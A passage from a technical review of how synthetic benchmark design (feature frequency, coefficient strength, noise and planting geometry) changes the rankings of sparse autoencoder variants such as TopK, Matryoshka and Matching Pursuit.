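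The comparison with the first benchmark is limited because plain TopK, the winner there, was not among the five variants. The Matryoshka SAE also had a training method designed for it, with a separate auxiliary loss for each nested portion of the dictionary that uses that portion's error to revive dead latents. The standard auxiliary loss gave worse Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0. JumpReLU's settings were also tuned for the synthetic data.

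To test whether the ranking depends on how often features fire, one experiment multiplied all the firing probabilities by a common factor and scaled the SAEs' L0 to match. With a factor of 0.5, for example, the SAEs had an L0 of 12.5 instead of 25. The overall order stayed the same, with Matryoshka best at finding features and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction. But the experiment changed only the overall firing level, not the shape of the distribution. The most frequent feature was still 800 times as common as the rarest, so the results don't show which method would win with equal frequencies or a longer tail.

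### L1 and TopK trade places as frequencies become unequal

Choi and colleagues varied the shape of the firing-frequency distribution by using four Zipf exponents. They combined these with four numbers of planted features, from 3,072 to 12,288, for 16 settings. The features fire independently, without any hierarchy, and the SAE always has as many latents as there are features. They trained each SAE for five passes over a million samples, with three random seeds.

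The table gives the matched cosine of the L1 SAE first and that of the TopK SAE second.

| Planted features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 0.943 | 0.702 / 0.886 | 0.334 / 0.755 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 / 0.810 | 0.899 / 0.803 | 0.369 / 0.695 | 0.163 / 0.551 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 / 0.227 | 0.509 / 0.463 | 0.359 / 0.512 | 0.181 / 0.445 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 / 0.181 | 0.437 / 0.297 | 0.270 / 0.354 | 0.167 / 0.356 |

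With equal frequencies, the two methods tie at 3,072 features, but L1 is far ahead at 9,216. Someone who tested only the smallest dictionary would conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter. The exponent has an even clearer effect, with L1 level or ahead in all eight settings where β is 0 or 0.5, and TopK ahead in all eight where β is 0.7 or 1. A designer can therefore determine which method wins by choosing the exponent, and all four values are plausible guesses about real models.

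The comparison is imperfect because Choi and colleagues kept the best of three values of k for TopK but adjusted L1's penalty to get a comparable sparsity, which they did not always achieve. With 3,072 features and β = 0.7, for instance, the L1 SAE had an L0 of 120 and TopK had 90. But the reversal also appears where the two were close. With 6,144 features and β = 1, L1 had an L0 of 56 and TopK had 60, and L1 still lost, 0.163 to 0.551.

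As in the first benchmark, unequal frequencies help a method that is otherwise failing. At 12,288 features, TopK's matched cosine rises from 0.181 to 0.356 as β goes from 0 to 1, because at least the common features become learnable. But at 3,072 features, where TopK recovers nearly every feature at β = 0, its matched cosine drops from 0.982 to 0.755.

Matching Pursuit reacts most sharply:

| Planted features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
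|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6,144 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Rare features can't be the whole reason for this collapse. With 3,072 features, going from β = 0.5 to β = 0.7 lowers the rarest feature's firing probability only from about 1% to 0.6%. The change is larger for the most frequent feature, which goes from firing on 55% of samples to firing on all of them. The second most frequent feature also ends up firing on every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss, which may be part of the problem here. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction also fails. With β = 1, its explained variance is below zero at every dictionary size, although it leads on explained variance in SynthSAEBench.

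In all 16 settings, the samples contain enough information to identify most of the planted features, including rare ones. ConSDL, the paper's own method, replaces the encoder with an optimiser that solves for each sample's coefficients during training, and its matched cosine was at least 0.92 in every setting. Its sparsity penalty was tuned for each setting, so its lead over the SAEs may be somewhat inflated.

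### The three rankings side by side

The fourth row of this table comes from an appendix in which Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. A dash means the study did not report that variant.

| | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, constant, recovery rate | – | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost none | almost none | – |
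| Korznikov and colleagues, log-uniform, recovery rate | – | 43% | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% | – |
| SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, matched cosine at L0 25 | 0.604 | – | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.793 | 0.693 |
| SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues, mean nearest cosine at k = 20 | – | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.441 | 0.309 | – |
| Choi and colleagues, 3,072 features, β = 0.5, matched cosine | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | – | 0.78 | 0.93 |

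Matryoshka fails in the first benchmark and wins the second. SynthSAEBench's hierarchy does not explain the win by itself, even though Matryoshka SAEs are meant to separate general features from specific ones. In the fourth row, Matryoshka comes last on the same generator. It is also last at k = 100, with 0.375 against TopK's 0.825.

The two SynthSAEBench rows use different scoring rules, so comparing their numbers takes care. If the mean ran over all 16,384 planted features, even 4,096 perfect latents would average only about 0.35, because most features would have no latent. TopK's 0.825 is far above that, so either the mean runs over the latents instead or the SAEs were much wider than 4,096. If it runs over the latents, the nearest-feature rule is more lenient than the one-to-one rule, yet BatchTopK scores 0.322 under the nearest-feature rule and 0.753 under the one-to-one rule at the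 same L0. The SAEs must then have been very different, presumably because of their training. If the SAEs were wider, their width is a second possible cause. In either case, something other than the generator accounts for much of the difference.

Unequal frequencies alone don't explain Matryoshka's win on SynthSAEBench. The sweep by Choi and colleagues includes the same exponent and 768 dimensions as SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka is behind TopK in all 16 settings. The win probably comes from some combination of the hierarchy, the narrow SAE, the special auxiliary loss and the rest of the training recipe. A useful experiment would be to train the SynthSAEBench version of Matryoshka on the same features with the trees removed, and then again with 16,384 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in one ablation that deeper trees didn't change the ranking, but they did not report a version without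 trees.

TopK does well in one study and poorly in another, although features fire about equally often in both. In the constant setting of Korznikov and colleagues, each feature fires with probability 0.00625, there are 32 features per dimension, and TopK recovers 99.9% of the features. In the sweep by Choi and colleagues, 9,216 features each fire with probability 0.0065 and there are only 12 features per dimension, but TopK's matched cosine is 0.227. The studies also differ in the number of dimensions, the number of features active at once (20 in the first, 60 in the second) and training, so these results don't show which difference matters.

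Comparisons within a study are safer. The two settings of Korznikov and colleagues isolate the effect of the firing model, as does each row of the L1 and TopK table. But down each column, L0 stays at about 60 as the number of features grows, so each feature also fires less often. With β = 0, its firing probability falls from 2% to 0.5%. L1's lead over TopK at 9,216 features could come from the larger number of features, their lower frequency or both.

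Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may be why earlier synthetic studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover planted features. A designer who can't settle on one firing model can report results separately for common and rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this for 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with a dictionary of the same size. It divides the features into five equal groups by frequency and reports each group's firing F1 and the share of features recovered at a cosine above 0.8. Adding techniques that revive dead latents improved the baseline SAEs substantially, including on the rarest features, but the BeFOND method stayed ahead in all five groups. The breakdown covers a single random seed, and the methods had different sparsity targets. Still, the designer's choice of frequencies is less likely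 to explain a lead in every group than a lead in the average, although another firing model could change what each method learns.

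## How strongly planted features fire, and the noise around them

A benchmark's designer also has to choose how strongly each feature fires. "Dog" could have the same coefficient every time it fires, or one that is close to zero in one sample and larger than any other feature's in the next. Current benchmarks and older, related ones mostly use one of four models for the coefficient.

- The constant model gives an active feature the same strength on every sample.
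- The rectified Gaussian model of SynthSAEBench is c = max(0, μ + σε), where ε is a standard normal draw. The mean μ falls from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and σ is typically about 0.5. The generator also multiplies a child's coefficient by its parent's coefficient divided by the parent's mean, so an unusually strong "dog" comes with a strong "golden retriever".
- The log-normal model of Korznikov and colleagues is c = exp(m + sε). It is always positive and has a long upper tail.
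- The zero-mean Gaussian model is c = σε, so half of all firings are negative and many are close to zero. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, use it.

The models differ in how many firings are very weak and in how much of the signal comes from the strongest ones. The table is based on the absolute values of nonzero coefficients, with s = 1 for the log-normal.

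| Coefficients | Firings below a fifth of the mean strength | Share of squared strength from the strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 10% |
| Rectified Gaussian, mean 4.5, spread 0.5 | 0% | 14% |
| Rectified Gaussian, mean 4.5, spread 10 | 11% | 40% |
| Zero-mean Gaussian | 13% | 44% |
| Log-normal | 13% | 76% |

The last column matters because the reconstruction error is squared. With log-normal coefficients, an SAE can capture three quarters of the signal from a tenth of the firings.

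Negative coefficients cause a separate problem because an ordinary latent cannot go below zero. It can represent only the positive or the negative half of a feature, so full recovery takes two latents pointing in opposite directions. If the benchmark counts every nonzero coefficient as a firing, a latent that fires on all the positive coefficients and nothing else has a recall of 0.5 and a firing F1 of 0.67.

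### What each selection rule keeps

The example from the first section, with planted directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how strength affects selection. Suppose each method is given the directions and must identify the two active features. The top-k rule keeps the two largest projections. The L1 rule chooses the exact reconstruction with the smallest total activation. The greedy search works like Matching Pursuit.

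| True coefficients | Top-k | L1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 3 at 1 | right | right | wrong |
| Feature 1 at 0.1, feature 3 at 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Feature 1 at 3, feature 2 at 1 | wrong | wrong | right |

In the second row, the sample is (0.7, 0.8) and the projections are 0.7, 0.8 and 1.06. Top-k keeps latents 2 and 3 because interference from feature 3 gives latent 2 a larger projection than latent 1, whose feature is weak. Greedy search picks latent 3 first and subtracts it, which removes the interference, and then finds latent 1. It does well when it can subtract a strong feature first. When the strengths are equal, as in the third row, it has to make its first pick with all the interference still present.

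The L1 column depends only on which pair fired. Features 1 and 3 always come out right. Features 1 and 2 always come out wrong, because using latent 3 gives their sum a smaller coefficient total. For example, (3, 1) is also 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₃, with a total of 3.5 instead of 4. In general, when there is no noise and the fit must be exact, whether L1 recovers the true features depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on their strengths.

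Feature strength matters once the penalty λ is large enough to affect reconstruction. L1 lowers a single latent's activation by λ/2, so at λ = 0.4 a coefficient of 0.1 becomes zero.

### An older result from compressed sensing

The same issue arises in compressed sensing, which recovers a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. The equation is the same as for planted features, but the solver is given the directions, so a test measures only how well it selects among them. In *Sparse Vector Distributions and Recovery from Compressed Sensing*, Sturm (2011) ran fifteen algorithms on 400-entry lists whose nonzero values came from seven distributions, with no added noise and 50 trials per setting.

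The distribution did reorder the solvers. L1 methods beat the greedy ones when every nonzero value was +1 or −1, and also for two distributions whose values cluster well away from zero. For the other four, the winner was either a greedy method or a method that smoothly approximates the count of nonzero values. With about 217 measurements, the limits below which every trial succeeded were:

| Nonzero values | L1 | Greedy |
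|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 76 | 48 |
| Laplacian (peaked at zero, with long tails) | 67 | 95 |

The greedy limit doubles, while the L1 limit hardly changes, as expected from the argument about signs. Numerical precision and the small number of trials may explain the slight change in the L1 limit. In the text, Sturm attributes the greedy figures to orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all its coefficients after each pick, but the caption of the corresponding plot names a variant that tries several randomised sequences of picks and keeps the best.

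The result is also relevant to the practice of testing methods on the hardest case. Earlier researchers had tuned their algorithms on ±1 values, reasoning that recovery would only get easier with other distributions. Recovery generally did get easier, but the ranking changed, with iterative hard thresholding overtaking another of their tuned algorithms on Laplacian, normal and uniform values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench has the same weakness, because even if it is right about difficulty, it doesn't show that methods will keep their rank.

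Sturm also found that the definition of success mattered more when many values were small. A common criterion accepts any solution whose error has a Euclidean length of at most 1% of the true list's. Suppose one of fifty nonzero values is 1 and the rest are 0.001. A solver that finds only the large value has an error of 0.7% and passes, despite missing the other 49. If all fifty were 1, missing a single value would leave an error of 14%. Sturm therefore ranked the algorithms by whether they found exactly the right set of nonzero entries.

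### Raising the spread in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a similar test on SAEs, which also have to learn the directions. They gave every feature in SynthSAEBench the same spread σ, raised it in steps from 0.5 to 10, and trained their five SAE variants at an L0 of 25 at each step.

Matched cosine improved as the spread grew, but firing F1 dropped for every variant, and so did explained variance at the high end. The L1 SAE had the lowest matched cosine of the five variants in the standard setting but the highest at high spread. The paper's summary that Matryoshka leads on both quality scores in every ablation is therefore wrong for matched cosine here.

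Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation for the two general trends is that strong firings make a direction stand out, while weak ones are hard to tell from superposition noise. Rough arithmetic supports this. A sample in the standard benchmark has a length of about 28, so its projection onto an unrelated direction in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 28/√768, or 1. A feature firing at 4.5 is far above this noise. If the spread is 10 and we ignore the trees, the noise doubles to about 2, and 11% of the positive coefficients fall below it. But the strongest feature in a sample now supplies about 20% of the squared length, up from about 5%, so its direction is much easier to learn.

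They say they are not sure why L1 comes out ahead. Sturm found the opposite pattern, with L1 doing relatively well when strengths were nearly constant and losing to greedy search when many values were small. One important difference is that an L1 SAE uses a single-step encoder, trained together with the dictionary, instead of solving the L1 problem for each sample, so the theory about signs does not cover it.

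The ablation is also confounded by a drop in the true L0. A normal draw with a mean of 4.5 and a spread of 10 is negative about a third of the time, and the generator sets negative coefficients to zero, which removes those firings. A child also stops firing when its parent's coefficient is zero, so the true L0 falls from about 34 to below 23. For the 4,096 most frequent features, it falls from about 25 to below 17. The SAEs' L0 stayed at 25, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had scaled it to match in their ablation of firing probabilities. An L0 that is too high lowers firing F1, so the mismatch may explain part of the decline. It may also hurt some variants more than others, which would affect the ranking. Repeating the experiment with L0 matched to the nonzero coefficients would help settle both points.

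### Does a coefficient of zero count as firing?

The paper counts a feature as firing when its indicator z is 1, but the generator sets z before it draws the coefficient. Taken literally, this definition still counts the vanished firings, so it requires a latent to detect features that added nothing to the sample.

If a latent catches every positive coefficient and never fires otherwise, its precision is 1 and its recall is the share of firings that survive, Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mean of 4.5, this gives:

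| Spread | Firings set to zero | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 18.4% | 0.816 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 32.6% | 0.674 | 0.805 |

Under that label, an SAE that detected every visible firing at a spread of 10 would appear to miss a third of the firings. F1 would then fall in the ablation even if the SAEs had not become worse.

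The benchmark's own scores rule out the literal reading, in which the label is the original indicator. In the earlier tree example, each child's indicator is 1 on 43.75% of all samples, but the child fires on only 4.5%. A detector that fired exactly when the child did would have a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.19 against the original indicator. All but 128 of the 4,096 most frequent features are children, so Matryoshka could not have averaged an F1 of 0.88 under that reading. The label must be taken after the generator applies the tree rules.

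That step most likely uses the coefficients. The benchmark is part of the SAELens software library, whose documentation, *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, describes a sampling function that returns each sample with its feature coefficients and no separate indicators. The tree rules also operate on those coefficients. An evaluation based on this output would naturally count a feature as firing when its coefficient is above zero. The documentation doesn't specify the test, but if the evaluation works this way, the cap disappears and the drop in F1 reflects real errors.

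Counting every coefficient above zero as a firing is a convention. A coefficient of 0.01 counts as much as one of 20, although no method could reliably detect it in noise of about 2. At a spread of 10, a latent that fires on every coefficient above 2 and none below has an F1 of 0.94. If the designer counted only coefficients above 2 as firings, the same latent would score 1. Hardly any coefficients in the standard benchmark are that small, so the choice of cutoff makes little difference there.

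### Added noise and superposition noise

Given the planted directions, a method can in principle calculate and subtract the superposition noise. Added noise, the ε in the generating equation, contains no information about the features, so it limits how much variance a method can explain without fitting the noise itself. SynthSAEBench has only superposition noise, which the designer can adjust by changing the number of dimensions.

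Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25 and the numbers of features and latents fixed. They scaled the amount of training data in proportion to D^0.6.

| Dimensions | Superposition noise on a projection | Typical coefficient divided by noise | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 103 million |
| 768 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 200 million |
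| 1,536 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 303 million |

The noise figures are estimates that take the sample length as 28 throughout.

When there were fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, four of the variants explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its matched cosine and firing F1 fell. A benchmark that scores methods on reconstruction would therefore show Matching Pursuit improving when it recovers the features less well.

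Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the greedy search overfits superposition noise. This may happen because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of a sample's squared length in 256 dimensions, compared with about 0.9% in 1,536. Matching Pursuit makes 25 such picks, each to fit what the earlier picks left over. With enough overlap, some latent nearly always fits the remainder reasonably well, whether or not its feature is present. A one-step encoder is less prone to this because it chooses all its latents at once instead of fitting each one to a remainder.

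Encoding the sample in more than one step does not always make an SAE worse, however. In Chanin's *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), the AI model Claude ran experiments to raise scores on SynthSAEBench. One change it found was an extra encoding step, in which the SAE selects its latents, subtracts their reconstruction, encodes the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to its original readings and selects again. Together with several other changes to Matryoshka, this raised firing F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and matched cosine from 0.78 to 0.84. One extra step worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the planted features less well, and Chanin suspects that it was exploiting superposition noise or correlations between features.

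A commenter on the post reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which checks whether each active latent really contributes to the reconstruction and switches off those that don't. This removed about a third of the active latents, which suggests that many of the false firings on this benchmark come from latents that hardly help the reconstruction. Both methods may be specialised to one generator. Chanin suspects some over-optimisation for this model, and the extra step at a weight of 0.3 seemed to break SAEs trained on language models.

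### Separating rare features from weak ones

Frequency and strength can also interact, especially in BatchTopK. Suppose BatchTopK keeps an average of one latent per sample in a batch of two samples. The first sample has activations of 3 and 2.5, and the second has only one, of 0.9. BatchTopK keeps both latents from the first sample and none from the second, whereas TopK would keep one from each. Oozeer and colleagues call this an "activation lottery", in which rare, strong features crowd out frequent, weaker ones. Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, first scores all latents over the batch, then chooses only from the highest-scoring ones.

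To test this, they planted 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and divided them into four buckets by frequency and strength. All coefficients were zero-mean Gaussian. They added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, so the signal had 100 times the power of the noise. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Bucket | Features | Firing probability | σ | Share of signal power |
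|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 265 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 9.7% |
| Frequent and strong | 237 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Rare and weak | 288 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Frequent and weak | 234 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 3.4% |

The stated firing probabilities imply an L0 of about 105, but the paper reports 61.5, so the frequent features probably fired less than 20% of the time. Either way, the rare, weak bucket has less than 1% of the signal power.

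Superposition noise, the interference from other features, matters much more here than added noise. On a typical projection, the interference is about 0.4, while the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A weak feature fires with an average strength of 0.16, well above the added noise but below the interference.

BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, the most an SAE could explain without reproducing any of the noise. But it could have missed all 288 rare, weak features and still explained more than 98%. Oozeer and colleagues planned to measure recovery separately for each bucket, using one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7, but the Sampled-SAEs trained badly on this data and the paper reports no recovery rates. BatchTopK therefore won on reconstruction, but we don't know which features it found.

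The proposed scoring rule may not fix the lottery. One version ranks latents by the square root of their summed squared activations. Oozeer and colleagues write that a feature firing at 10 on half the samples would outrank one firing at 100 on 5% of them. But over 100 samples, the scores are about 71 and 224, so the rare feature ranks higher. In their buckets, too, a rare, strong feature scores about 1.6 times as high as a frequent, weak one if the activations match the planted coefficients.

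## The geometry in which features are planted

A benchmark designer must choose the coordinates in which to plant features, as well as how often and how strongly they fire. Most generators draw random directions of length one, so no dimension is special. In a real network, though, a layer can stretch some directions far more than others, so directions that are well spread out before the layer can be close together after it. Planting the features before the stretch rather than after it can reverse the ranking of methods, even when every method receives the same information.

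Xiao and Wilson's *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) demonstrated the reversal for a network's readout, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible output. Researchers can train an SAE on these scores, which include the readout's scaling, or undo the scaling first. Either version can be converted into the other, so both contain the same information.

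Xiao and Wilson's generator has 16 random directions in eight dimensions. Each sample is the sum of two of them, weighted by coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5. The readout multiplies the eight dimensions by factors spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with the largest 100 times the smallest. They trained TopK SAEs with twelve random seeds, converted the learned directions back to the coordinates in which the features were planted, and scored them by signed cosine similarity under a one-to-one matching with the planted directions.

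| | Trained on unscaled coordinates | Trained on scaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted before scaling | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| Planted after scaling | 0.482 | 0.836 |

The two scores of 0.836 are equal by construction because the SAE receives identical inputs in both cases, so only the other two scores provide evidence. Sixteen random directions would score roughly 0.5 under this rule, since in eight dimensions some of them fall fairly close to the features by chance. With the wrong coordinates, the SAEs therefore did about as well as random directions.

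These runs lasted only 160 weight updates, but the mismatched SAEs still did worse with more training. In a separate experiment with 480 updates and twice the data, features planted before scaling had a recovery of 0.913 in unscaled coordinates and 0.506 in scaled ones. A third experiment used 6,000 updates and scored firing F1, which doesn't depend on the coordinates used to measure cosine similarity. Removing the scaling raised F1 by 0.41 in one setting and lowered it by 0.45 in another that differed only in where the features were planted.

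### Why the order reverses

An SAE minimises squared error, and scaling changes how much each dimension counts. If the readout multiplies dimension j by σⱼ, an error e in the unscaled coordinates becomes a squared error of

σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + … + σ₈²e₈²

in the scaled ones. With factors of 100 and 1, equal errors in two dimensions count in the ratio 10,000 to 1. If the planted signal is about equally strong in all eight dimensions, the most amplified dimension supplies 73% of the scaled variance and the top two supply 93%. The bottom four together supply 0.5%, so an SAE can get half of the dimensions wrong at almost no cost. The matched cosine counts all eight equally.

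Suppose there are only two dimensions, the readout multiplies the first by 100, and two of the planted directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their cosine is −0.28, so they are easy to tell apart. After scaling they become (60, 0.8) and (60, −0.8), with a cosine of 0.9996. One latent along (1, 0) can then reconstruct both with an error of 0.02% of their squared length, compared with 64% in the unscaled coordinates.

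If the designer plants the features after scaling, undoing the scaling distorts them instead. It divides the first dimension by 100, so (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) become (0.006, 0.8) and (−0.006, 0.8), which are almost identical. Because the eight factors are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, dividing by them produces the same shares of variance as multiplying by them, but in the opposite order, which is probably why the two mismatched scores are so similar.

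For features planted before scaling, recovery in scaled coordinates fell gradually as the ratio of the largest to the smallest scaling factor grew, from 0.91 at a ratio of 1 to 0.86 at 3, 0.74 at 10, 0.63 at 30 and 0.51 at 100.

Error weights explain only part of the gap. When Xiao and Wilson trained an SAE on scaled inputs but divided the scaling out of the loss, recovery was 0.628, compared with 0.484 for ordinary training on scaled inputs and 0.818 for training on unscaled ones. Correcting the loss therefore closed 43% of the gap. The encoder still received scaled inputs. To respond to a dimension that the readout has shrunk a hundredfold, it needs weights a hundred times as large, and 160 small updates may be too few to grow them. When Xiao and Wilson also undid the scaling at the encoder and decoder, the results matched unscaled training to numerical precision.

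The choice of coordinates for measuring the cosine is also a convention. The latent along (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8) in the unscaled coordinates and above 0.999 in the scaled ones. A designer who planted features before scaling but measured cosines afterward would credit that latent with finding both features.

Whitening, a standard preprocessing step that gives the data equal variance in every direction, produced a higher firing F1 than unscaled coordinates in 34 of 36 comparisons. Xiao and Wilson did not establish why. One likely reason is that random planted directions spread the variance almost evenly in the coordinates where they are planted, so whitening roughly restores those coordinates, whichever ones were used. A language model's features may not be spread so evenly.

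### Clusters instead of directions

Different types of SAE can also suit different geometries. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the region of input space in which a latent can fire to work out what each type of SAE assumes. They also designed SpaDE, an SAE that compares each sample with learned points called prototypes and turns the distances into weights that add up to one.

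| SAE | Where a latent fires | What it presupposes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| L1, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | within a range of angles | concepts differ in angle and have equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a prototype | concepts lie at a distance from one another |

Their synthetic tests plant clusters of points instead of directions. Each sample belongs to exactly one cluster, and a latent counts as recovering a concept if it fires on that concept's cluster and no other.

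One test had clusters at different distances from the origin in two dimensions, and no straight line could separate the nearer clusters from all the others. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent that fires on the right cluster and two others of the same size has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

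The other test had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, and the clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A k of 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but far too small for the 126-dimensional one. The other three types could use more latents on clusters with more dimensions, and with the right settings, the number SpaDE used followed the true number of dimensions almost exactly.

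SpaDE won both tests, but the planted geometry suits it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes between concepts as directions and concepts as points. If concepts are directions, reconstructions fill a cone, so doubling a sample gives another valid one, whereas if they are points, reconstructions are weighted averages and stay inside a bounded shape. A generator that adds up 34 features of varying strength poses a very different problem from one that picks a single cluster.

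Hindupur and colleagues also tested SpaDE on real activations, where its best latents tracked parts of speech and image classes more closely than the other SAEs' latents. Those labels are also mutually exclusive, so the results support SpaDE for categories more than for features that occur together. The researchers acknowledge this restriction and SpaDE's reliance on distance, and conclude that there may be no single best SAE.

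### Two tests on a tree

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and tested it on a small tree of planted features. Child features fire only when their parent does, all features have constant strength, and the SAEs have 20 latents for data in 20 dimensions. They built the tree to provoke a known failure in which a parent's latent stops firing whenever a child fires.

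The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted directions with only slight overlap, and its parent latents kept firing alongside the children. The plain SAE, the only other method in this test, showed the expected failure. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the measured rate of this failure was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. These results are good evidence that Matryoshka fixes the problem it was designed to fix, but they do not show how well it recovers features without a hierarchy.

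Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) reused the code for the tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which introduced the Matching Pursuit SAE. Their version has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Every sample contains one parent and at most one child. Parent and child directions are at right angles, but the cosine similarity between directions within a group of siblings can be raised to about 0.9.

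Matching Pursuit recovered the planted directions and coefficients exactly at similarities of 0 and 0.3, and partially at 0.6. At 0.9 every method did badly. The plain SAE and BatchTopK merged parents with children. Matryoshka sometimes avoided this but pushed siblings apart, and it failed in some runs even when the siblings were at right angles.

This geometry removes the situation in which greedy selection fails. Suppose a sample contains a parent with coefficient 1.6 and a child with coefficient 1.4, and the child has a sibling at a cosine of 0.6. The projections onto the planted directions are 1.6 for the parent, 1.4 for the child and 0.84 for the sibling. Matching Pursuit selects the parent, subtracts it without changing the child's projection, and then selects the child. It never selects the sibling, however similar the two siblings are, as long as their directions differ. Selection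 would be exact if the SAE had the planted directions, so the failures at a cosine of 0.9 must come from learning them.

The stopping rule also suits the data. Costa and colleagues set an average L0 of 1.36 for the other SAEs, but let Matching Pursuit stop once the remainder was shorter than 0.05. Because the data has no added noise, picking the right one or two features leaves no remainder, so Matching Pursuit can stop at the correct number of active features. Substantial noise would leave a remainder even after the right picks, and the rule would no longer give the correct number.

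### A benchmark built from a theory's assumptions

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench to satisfy the assumptions of their own theory. Each sample is a weighted sum of unit-length directions, the weights are never negative, and the features are sparse, with each of the 1,000 active in 1% of samples.

The benchmark meets these assumptions, but its features fire too often for one of the theory's main steps to be useful. Tang and colleagues approximate the loss by treating features one at a time, assuming that each of the n features fires with probability at most 1/n. That allows an average of at most one active feature per sample, but the benchmark averages ten. Their bound on the error of the approximation is n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest possible reconstruction error and 1 − S is the firing probability. For the benchmark, the bound is 100C, which is too large to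 constrain the error.

The paper's own technique, feature anchoring, pulls some latents towards known directions during training. On this benchmark, the known directions are a random subset of the planted ones, and the score covers only the remaining features. The table gives recovery rates at the 0.95 threshold.

| | Ordinary training | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
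| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| L1 | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the anchored features from the score avoids giving credit for the supplied answers. Anchoring still has an advantage over ordinary training, because correct directions for some features reduce interference in learning the others. A user with a language model would have to supply approximate directions. Anchoring also turns a near tie between TopK and BatchTopK into a lead of almost two percentage points for BatchTopK.

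### The same methods on other benchmarks

| Method | On the test introduced with it | On other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SpaDE | F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster | absent from SynthSAEBench's published comparison and from the Linear Representation Bench |
| Matryoshka | recovers the tree | leads on SynthSAEBench, but trails TopK in all 16 settings of Choi and colleagues |
| Matching Pursuit | exact recovery up to a sibling similarity of 0.3 | lowest firing F1 on SynthSAEBench, but a matched cosine of 0.99 in some settings of Choi and colleagues |
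| Feature anchoring | raises recovery for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka | absent from SynthSAEBench's published comparison |

Matching Pursuit's results don't follow the geometry its designers had in mind. Costa and colleagues warn that it may be poorly suited to features without a hierarchy, yet it excels on Choi and colleagues' generator, which has no hierarchy, when all features fire equally often. It does badly on SynthSAEBench, which has 128 trees. One possible explanation is superposition noise, since many more features overlap in each SynthSAEBench sample. The version tested on SynthSAEBench also makes a fixed number of picks, without the early stopping that helped on the small tree.

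The ranking on the Linear Representation Bench also differs from those in other settings. BatchTopK and Matryoshka nearly match TopK there but fall far behind it in Korznikov and colleagues' setting with equal firing probabilities. JumpReLU recovers nothing on the Linear Representation Bench but nearly matches BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench.

### What the lower-bound argument supports

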